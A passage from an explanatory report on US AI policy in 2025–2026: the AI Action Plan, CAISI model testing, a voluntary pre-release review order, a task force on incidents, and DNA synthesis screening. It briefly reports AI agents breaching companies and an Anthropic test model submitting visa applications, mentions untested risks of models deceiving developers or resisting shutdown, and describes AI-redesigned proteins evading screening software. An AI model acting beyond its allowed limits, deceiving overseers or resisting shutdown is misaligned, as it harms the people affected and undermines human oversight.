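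Protection from theft is most directly connected to the race. A spy who copies the files that contain a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The White House asked defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, along with CAISI, to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. It also wanted data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies to meet standards for resisting "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", but AI companies' own data centers would not have to meet them. In June 2026 Trump signed a memo that told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

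The race with China has little to do with the proposals on incident response, which the White House simply called prudent. Emergency teams would get procedures and portable equipment for AI failures, and federal agencies' security chiefs would consult their chief AI officers. A new center would share information about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. These measures would prepare the possible victims of an incident, but they include no request for AI developers to report their own systems' failures to the government.

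### What Biden had required

Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion) had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

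Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it becomes outdated as better methods let companies train equally capable models with fewer operations.

Under Biden, too, companies could release models without the government's approval, and his administration's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. The biggest change under Trump was therefore in disclosure. Biden had required a company to tell the Commerce Department if its tests showed that its model could help design a weapon. Under the plan, the company could keep that result to itself unless it had agreed to share it.

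### What the plan left out

The plan does not require companies to submit models for testing, and it does not set a level of danger at which anyone must act. If CAISI found that a new model could guide an amateur through making nerve gas, the plan would not help officials decide whether to ask for a delay, or what to do if the company refused.

Such a threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a model can complete an attack on a company's network in one of every ten attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is about 65% for 10 attempts and 90% for 22. Whether the model is dangerous therefore depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. Officials would also have to decide how well defended the test network should be, and whether a skilled hacker should help the model. These numbers could reasonably be left to specialists, but the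 AI Action Plan doesn't ask them to choose any.

The AI Action Plan does not mention artificial general intelligence, referring only to "frontier" models and "unforeseen risks". It uses the word "alignment" for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and for coordinating export controls with allies, not for whether AI does what people intend. Biden's order had listed evading human control among the dangers of powerful models.

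This omission fits the market-share view of the race, but it also affects what the government tests for. The plan calls for CAISI to look for weapons and hacking risks, and for backdoors in foreign systems. It does not call for tests of whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down, which someone worried about losing control of AI would want to know first.

Others in Washington did use the term. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have had the Pentagon monitor China's progress toward artificial general intelligence. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). If that name applies to every chatbot, officials still need another for a system that outperforms people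 at everything.

### CAISI's agreements and resources

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

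Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because when a model refuses a request, testers learn little about whether it could have carried out the task. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without its safeguards and 3 with them. The first figure shows roughly what a spy could do with stolen weights, and the second shows what an ordinary customer could do. Testers with only the public version might conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

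The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so officials can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

CAISI had few resources for this work. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, far less than a leading company spends on training a frontier model. Frazier (2025) noted in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* that NIST had lost many employees and that morale was falling. The White House had nevertheless given it jobs ranging from evaluating Chinese models to setting standards for secure data centers. The House was then proposing to cut the Commerce Department's budget by 2.5%. In the plan, the White House recommended recruiting leading AI researchers, but the plan could not provide money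 to pay them.

More than 40 evaluations is a respectable number for a small office, but the total does not show how thorough they were or how often they led developers to change a model.

### Does testing matter if nobody has to act on it?

Testing may change little if the developer can ignore the results. The developer decides whether to hand over its model, what to fix and when to release it. A competitor that skips the test may reach customers first, so the developers most willing to cooperate could lose the most.

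Supporters can reply that testing prepares the government to act later. Good tests take months to develop, and companies need time to trust officials with unreleased models. If the government waited for a disaster before hiring its first experts, it would probably write bad rules in a hurry. Testing can also help even if companies face no penalties. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and few chief executives would want to release a model after officials warned them that it could help terrorists.

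The cutoff of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 provides some evidence for each side. It showed that officials could act against a model without a law on testing, so they could act on what they learned about models. But the measure was crude, which suggests that the government still had no well-prepared response to a dangerous model almost two years after the first testing agreements.

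### The order of 2 June 2026

By then officials had good reason to worry about hacking, because Anthropic's leaders had warned the White House in March about the power of its new system. British and American test results published in July, after the order, supported that concern by showing that leading American models completed most of the steps in a simulated attack on a company network.

On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order begins by attributing America's lead partly to its refusal to burden AI companies with regulation. Much of the order concerns defense against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

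The Treasury Department also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones they found and decide which to fix first. Without coordination, several companies scanning the same software could report the same flaws. Setting priorities is useful because an AI model may find flaws faster than programmers can fix them.

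Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review of new models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities.
2. They set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
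3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

The review period is "up to" 30 days, so a company could comply by giving officials access for only a weekend. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, rather than at public release, so officials may have more time before the public gets it. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not qualify for review.

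Trump also wrote that nothing in this section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The clause stops officials from using this section to require a license, but it doesn't affect their powers under other laws. The administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models the same month.

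### Ninety days or thirty

Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing.

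A May draft of the order had given the government 90 days for its review, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), a brief item on a small website. The item, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, says the White House dropped that draft because it might make the United States less competitive with China.

Accounts differ on how much changed. BGR calls the final order "scaled-back", while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both could be right, since replacing 90 with 30 changes only one number but shortens the period by two-thirds. Another possibility is that the drafters had already made this change when the draft leaked.

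A 90-day wait before release would have shortened the US capability lead, perhaps about six months, by much less than 90 days. Companies already test their models before release, and officials could run their tests at the same time. A developer could also keep using the model internally to build the next one, although delayed sales would cost it money. Thirty days may be enough for testers to run a set of hacking tasks, which computers can do in parallel, but it is probably too short to study whether a model helps amateurs do laboratory work.

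Officials also cited competition to defend the order. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing* quotes Kratsios praising AI as a tool to protect infrastructure and "stay ahead of adversaries". Officials could use the race to justify both having a review and keeping it short.

### A secret framework

The White House soon began pressing companies to take part. By 24 June it was urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). A month later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether the process was truly voluntary.

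The administration finalized the framework in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went to Washington on 4 August to review it. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, which models they covered or who the trusted partners were.

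It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and criminals could learn which attacks work. But those risks don't explain why a startup can't read how to apply for a review or how long one takes.

Secrecy also helps large companies. They can plan a release around a threshold they know, and a trusted partner can find and fix flaws in its own software before competitors see the model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A staged release suits them badly anyway, because they can't withdraw the weights once published. Groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

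By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. "Licensing" is a strong word, since a company can legally refuse the process. But a developer that has just watched officials cut off Anthropic's foreign customers may not feel free to refuse. A developer that can't read the rules also can't show that officials broke them. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that Americans should not have to accept powerful AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

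### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

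Officials think the accord may have more force than that. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that they expect audits and reports to boards to have serious consequences under securities law. If a company told investors that its controls worked after an auditor had found the opposite, it could face a fraud case, which gives directors a reason to read the audits. But securities law protects investors from false statements, so it would do little to stop a company from taking a reckless risk that it disclosed honestly.

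On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Bessent were also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton said its purpose was to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests came first (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026).

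The group first met on 15 October and gave itself three committees, which Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists:

| Committee | Leader |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC |

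Michael's committee was to design a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The plan's own proposals on incidents had not called for any action by developers. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. If companies have no legal duty to report, it is unclear what the government could do to one that stayed silent.

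The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A review shortly before release could easily come too late for an incident like this, because a model can cause trouble while its developer is still testing it.

The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Sacks, whose concerns had reportedly stopped the May draft, was to lead the study.

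His role reflects a division within the administration. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried about slowing development. Kupor argued against writing rules based on "a static set of knowledge", because such rules could have unintended effects as the technology changes. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but a duty to report serious accidents would not become outdated as quickly as those rules.

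### Did the administration follow the plan?

The administration mostly kept the plan's voluntary approach, but it added a threshold, put security agencies in charge of setting it, and began to demand incident reports.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | The plan, 2025 | The June order and later practice, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing by the government | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, under a secret framework |
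| Reports from developers | Compulsory for the largest models | None | Officials demand prompt warnings but have made no new rule |
| Threshold | 10^26 training operations | None | Classified measure of hacking ability |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and CISA design the review |

CAISI's agreements are the clearest case of officials carrying out the plan, and NIST cites the plan as a reason for renegotiating them. The June order also fits the plan's general approach, because companies can decline the review. But Trump did not mention CAISI in the order and gave its parent agency only a consulting role. In practice, the Commerce Department manages the reviews, which Curi says had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. CAISI may therefore have kept more of its role in testing than the order suggests.

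Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's attention to national security looked prescient, but that the White House's response to security weaknesses had "veered" from the plan. That description fits the June cutoff, which was neither voluntary nor a partnership with the developer. It fits the June order less well, since a voluntary review is a natural extension of what the plan proposed.

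In early December 2026, the task force was less than halfway through its 120 days, which end in mid-February 2027. Federal law still did not require developers to submit frontier models for testing before release.

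## Biosecurity and the screening of DNA orders

Under the plan's last heading, "Invest in Biosecurity", the White House asked for an enforced requirement, which it had avoided for model testing. The requirement would apply to laboratories that buy synthetic DNA rather than to AI developers. The White House justified it by the danger alone, writing that AI could help find cures but could also "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The section does not mention China, rivals or the race.

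It made three recommendations:

1. Institutions that receive federal money for scientific research would have to use DNA suppliers and DNA-making machines with robust checks on both orders and customers. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
2. OSTP would bring officials and companies together to work out how suppliers could share data on customers who might be fraudulent or malicious.
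3. CAISI would keep building and updating tests of AI models for national security risks. This repeats, word for word, a recommendation from the section on frontier models.

### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send a supplier its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and get the molecule by mail. Each letter stands for a nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The rules for screening these orders also cover RNA, a related molecule, so officials call the practice "nucleic acid synthesis screening".

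Scientists can rebuild some viruses from ordered DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by researchers at the RAND think tank, describes how a team in New York made infectious poliovirus in 2002 without starting from a live virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. The fragment had 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters and was harmless, but the story showed that many suppliers did not check what they sold.

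Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares each stretch of the order with databases of known organisms. Under the usual method, it flags a stretch if the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin. An expert then checks whether the flag is a false alarm. The supplier also confirms who the customer is and, for a flagged sequence, whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. An odd method of payment, or a project that doesn't fit the customer's job, is a reason to ask more questions or contact the FBI.

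The expert's time is the expensive part of screening, because the price of DNA has fallen steadily. If a biologist who earns $60 an hour spends an hour on a false alarm over a $30 fragment, the check costs twice what the order brings in. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic comparison against a set list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal after criticism. A careful supplier still bears costs that a careless competitor avoids, so it has a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone.

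### Twenty years of the same proposals

The plan's ideas were old. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church suggested a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different suppliers, an idea much like the plan's second recommendation. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that government-funded researchers use only suppliers that met common screening standards. Officials instead published voluntary guidance in 2010, partly because they could update it more easily than a law.

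The Biden administration made following the guidance a condition of funding through the White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which Biden's executive order on AI had required. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages of screening. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for short sequences that someone could join into a dangerous one.

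In its comments on the future AI Action Plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" this framework. The framework was already in doubt because Trump had revoked the order behind it. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first start date, he signed a new order on biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The White House published the AI Action Plan 11 days before that deadline. On screening, the plan therefore mostly restated an instruction Trump had already given.

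### The replacement arrives 15 months late

OSTP missed the deadline of 3 August 2025, and for more than a year it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the May order had cancelled the funding requirements, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the old framework as in force until OSTP replaced it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, acknowledged that it could not determine by July 2026 whether there was a new version.

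The White House finally published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, explains the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
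| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that screening works | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies and tests the screening services |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Covers their sale | The machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |

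This is close to the plan's first recommendation. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

It will not be in full force until October 2027, a year after the date Biden's officials had set for screening down to 50 nucleotides. There is less sign of the plan's second recommendation, that suppliers share information with one another. The reporting rules that NTI describes send information to federal authorities instead. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on a report in Science, Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that someone could buy many pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit from different companies and then join them. An exchange between suppliers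 would help because no single supplier would see the whole order.

王 also reports objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. The policy covers newly sold benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back the many already in laboratories. Scientists can also alter DNA without ordering it. Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

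The public list of approved suppliers that the health department will keep, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, creates another difficulty. Laboratories need the list to comply. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants policies to leave criminals unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A supplier missing from the list may still check orders, but criminals would know to try unlisted suppliers first.

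### Buyers without federal money

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. The rule is less protective than it sounds, because a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant and so could choose where to buy. The rule does more against insiders, who are a real danger. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

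The funding rule can still affect private buyers indirectly. A supplier that sells to both private buyers and buyers covered by the rule may find it simpler to screen every order, and Esvelt hopes many will. NTI replies that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to accept the cost. The White House wrote in the policy that it should encourage screening of all orders, but included no way to enforce this.

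Suppliers abroad are a larger gap. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The United States has some influence over them because American customers make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a rule for the whole American market would push foreign companies to screen in order to sell there. Suppliers that sell only in countries without rules would be unaffected.

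Trump's May 2025 order recognized the domestic gap. It gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to propose any legislation they needed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, 2025). The AI Action Plan did not recommend a rule on private buyers.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would cover them. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to issue screening regulations within a year of the bill becoming law. The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is.

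Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills. In 2021, years before the same argument arose in the fight over AI preemption, a Maryland technology association objected that a state screening bill would contribute to a patchwork of state laws, and said the matter needed federal regulation. The sponsors withdrew the bill, and no federal law followed.

### How much AI adds to the danger

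The best experiment on whether chatbots help amateurs in the laboratory found little effect. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance can easily explain.

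This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because reading correct instructions evidently did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though again the differences were not statistically significant. The trial also did not test how much AI could help a trained biologist, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

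Developers' own judgments in 2026 were more worrying. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The thresholds do not measure harm, because Anthropic can add safeguards as a precaution without proof that any customer could build a weapon.

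AI can also weaken screening. Programs that design proteins can change a toxin's sequence while trying to preserve what it does, so software that looks for close matches may miss it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that redesigned proteins got past existing screening software. Updated software caught most but not all of them. The team worked on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

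CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that screening based on lists will probably fail to detect AI-generated biological agents over time. NIST has been developing tests of whether screening software can recognize what a sequence does, which should be harder to evade. In November 2026 Monrad and colleagues wrote that, given the abilities of AI agents, many current screening methods might be inadequate without further updates. They also pointed to new ways of assembling long DNA from short pieces, and conceded that screening might one day become less useful than they had hoped.

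For now, the case for screening does not depend on how much AI helps. Suppliers had reason to check DNA orders before chatbots existed, and the checks work whichever model the customer used. This is especially valuable with open-weight models, because a supplier can still refuse an order from a user who has removed all of the model's safeguards.

### Why agreement did not bring a rule sooner

China hawks, accelerationists and safety advocates could all support this proposal, for different reasons. Cotton, a prominent hawk, had warned of a Chinese biological threat after federal agents found an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas. His bill with Klobuchar also states that the United States risks losing its lead in biotechnology to foreign adversaries, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. The White House had left this race argument out of the plan's biosecurity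 section.

Screening appeals to accelerationists because it does not restrict AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, helped organize the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, which was easy for them because the rule would bind another industry. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, even though their companies would have to pay for the checks.

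The manufacturers' support makes sense if a common rule stops competitors from undercutting them. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that companies meeting American standards would gain an advantage, while others would lose access to the world's largest market. This is the opposite of the plan's usual claim that rules slow American companies down. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge the risk that large suppliers will welcome costs that small ones can't afford. They suggest clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers could buy the checks instead of building their own systems.

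Screening DNA orders gives safety advocates a safeguard that still works if an AI company's own protections fail. They want further measures, including tests of models, and can keep asking for them while supporting screening.

Despite wide agreement on screening, the rule had not been written and no one had been paid to run it. Mehta and Hopkins blame staff and budget cuts at the health department, disputes over jurisdiction, and a Congress that was passing very few laws. The administration added to the delay by ordering a replacement for the old framework before it had a new one. The agreement itself may have made the work easier to postpone, because no camp was pushing to finish it before an opponent could stop it. Trump issued a major order on state AI laws and another on model testing while the screening policy was overdue.

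A lack of funding could cause the next delay. NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will arrive in time for so much work. Congress could provide the money and set a rule for private buyers, but any bill it has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

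## How hawks, accelerationists and safety advocates judged the plan as a whole

The first reviews of the AI Action Plan were much more favorable than AI policy specialists had expected. Frazier scrolled through three social networks in the hours after the White House published the plan and found "a fairly uniform, positive assessment". The New York Times was an exception, with the headline "Trump Plans to Give A.I. Developers a Free Hand". Most reviewers gave their verdicts within days, so they judged the plan's text rather than what agencies later did.

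### China hawks

Hawks in Congress judged the plan mainly by its sections on chips. Moolenaar, one of the leading hawks in the House, spoke at two events on 22 July 2025, the day before the plan came out. He said export controls should keep China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). But he also said the administration had lifted the H20 ban for "a reason I very much agree with", which was to make American technology the global standard and earn revenue, as The Tribune's *US lawmaker warns against H20 chip sales to China* reported. So he shared the goal of gaining market share but did not think it justified selling these chips to China.

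Cotton's office and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, welcomed the proposal on chip location checks, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). They were already backing the Chip Security Act, so the White House had endorsed an idea of theirs. Five days after the launch, two senior House Democrats who work on China and foreign affairs sent Lutnick a letter condemning the administration for using chip controls as leverage in trade talks, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025).

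Mast came closest to endorsing the whole document. He said his committee would turn "pretty much all parts" of it into law, according to MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*. But his priorities were to keep chips from Chinese military users and to let American and allied companies buy the best chips first.

Moolenaar's eight-part program, in the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, was stricter than the plan. The White House wanted to explore location checks for advanced chips with industry, whereas Moolenaar would require companies to report which city or state a chip was in and to notify the Commerce Department if someone tampered with it or diverted it to China. He also wanted rich partner countries to match their AI deals with investment in American infrastructure, a condition that the plan did not include.

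Security think tanks reviewed more of the plan, and often complained that it didn't match the administration's other policies. *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, by Brandt, Duffy, Doshi and colleagues, collects the views of seven experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. Rush Doshi, a China specialist, wrote that the plan was "in tension with policy" because of H20 chip sales to China. He thought the plan left open whether those sales were a single exception or the start of a looser policy. The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales as well showed that the policy was loosening.

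Kat Duffy, who works on technology policy at the council, doubted that the State Department could win arguments in international bodies after firing many of its technology experts. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* made a similar complaint and graded the plan "would be real nice if it happens". In *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work*, Montgomery and Siskind (2025), who work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, called the plan "sometimes admirably thoughtful" but also vague and contradictory.

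Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) objected to the word "dominance." In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), he argued that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and that talk of dominance would make American AI harder to sell.

Some security experts liked the plan because they read it as a move away from denying technology to China. In CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), James Lewis wrote that export controls "won't preserve the U.S. lead", but that building AI infrastructure around the world would put American technology at the center of the digital economy. Doshi had emphasized the plan's promise to deny adversaries computing power. Both readings are fair because the plan contains both ideas.

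### Accelerationists

The warmest praise came from people who had disliked Biden's approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan a "giant leap in the right direction" and "a breath of fresh air" compared with Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act. The technology policy writer Juan Londono found it refreshing that the administration had moved away from "the pessimism that was reigning in AI policy". Musk's xAI praised the plan as a step toward "even faster innovation". Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, also approved. The pseudonymous "Beff Jezos", a leading accelerationist, complimented Ball by telling him, in internet slang, that he had dropped his crown.

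The foundation did, however, want some government oversight of AI companies. It thought extremely powerful, autonomous AI was plausible within 18 months, and argued that leading developers should not have the option of withholding relevant information from the government. The plan contained nothing that strict and relied on companies to cooperate. The foundation also wanted protection against government surveillance with AI, which it called the plan's main omission on civil liberties.

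Libertarians objected to the plan's spending. Reason's *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation* praised the deregulation but attacked the support for research, worker training and manufacturing. It argued that taxpayers had no need to add more money, mainly because private investors had put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. The comparison also weakens the case for urgent deregulation, because investors spent that money under the rules the magazine wanted to remove.

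Two other supporters of faster progress wished the White House had planned for worst-case outcomes. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, agreed that comprehensive regulation was the wrong approach, but worried about machines that could "outthink their creators". The attorney Michael Rosen, in *Two cheers* (Washington Examiner, 2025), considered a civilization-ending disaster very unlikely, but still wanted AI companies to build in some kind of "kill switch".

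### Safety advocates

Safety advocates had expected the plan to ignore their concerns. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* collected their reactions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. They liked the sections on interpretability research, CAISI, chip location checks and DNA screening. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute saw steps in the right direction but called the plan "at best a start".

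Mowshowitz drew the sharpest distinction between the plan's rhetoric and its proposals. He disliked the rhetoric, starting with the opening lines about a race, in which the White House promised a golden age and mentioned no danger that might prevent it. But he thought the proposals were "far superior to the rhetoric". He usually complained that they were too weak, and he had only two worries about what they might do. Officials could use the bias rule to impose their own opinions on AI models, or stretch the funding condition to punish states for any AI law. He judged the plan "net helpful".

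He also doubted that open models could stay "founded on American values", since anyone can retrain them. He feared small businesses that got used to open models might eventually choose Chinese ones.

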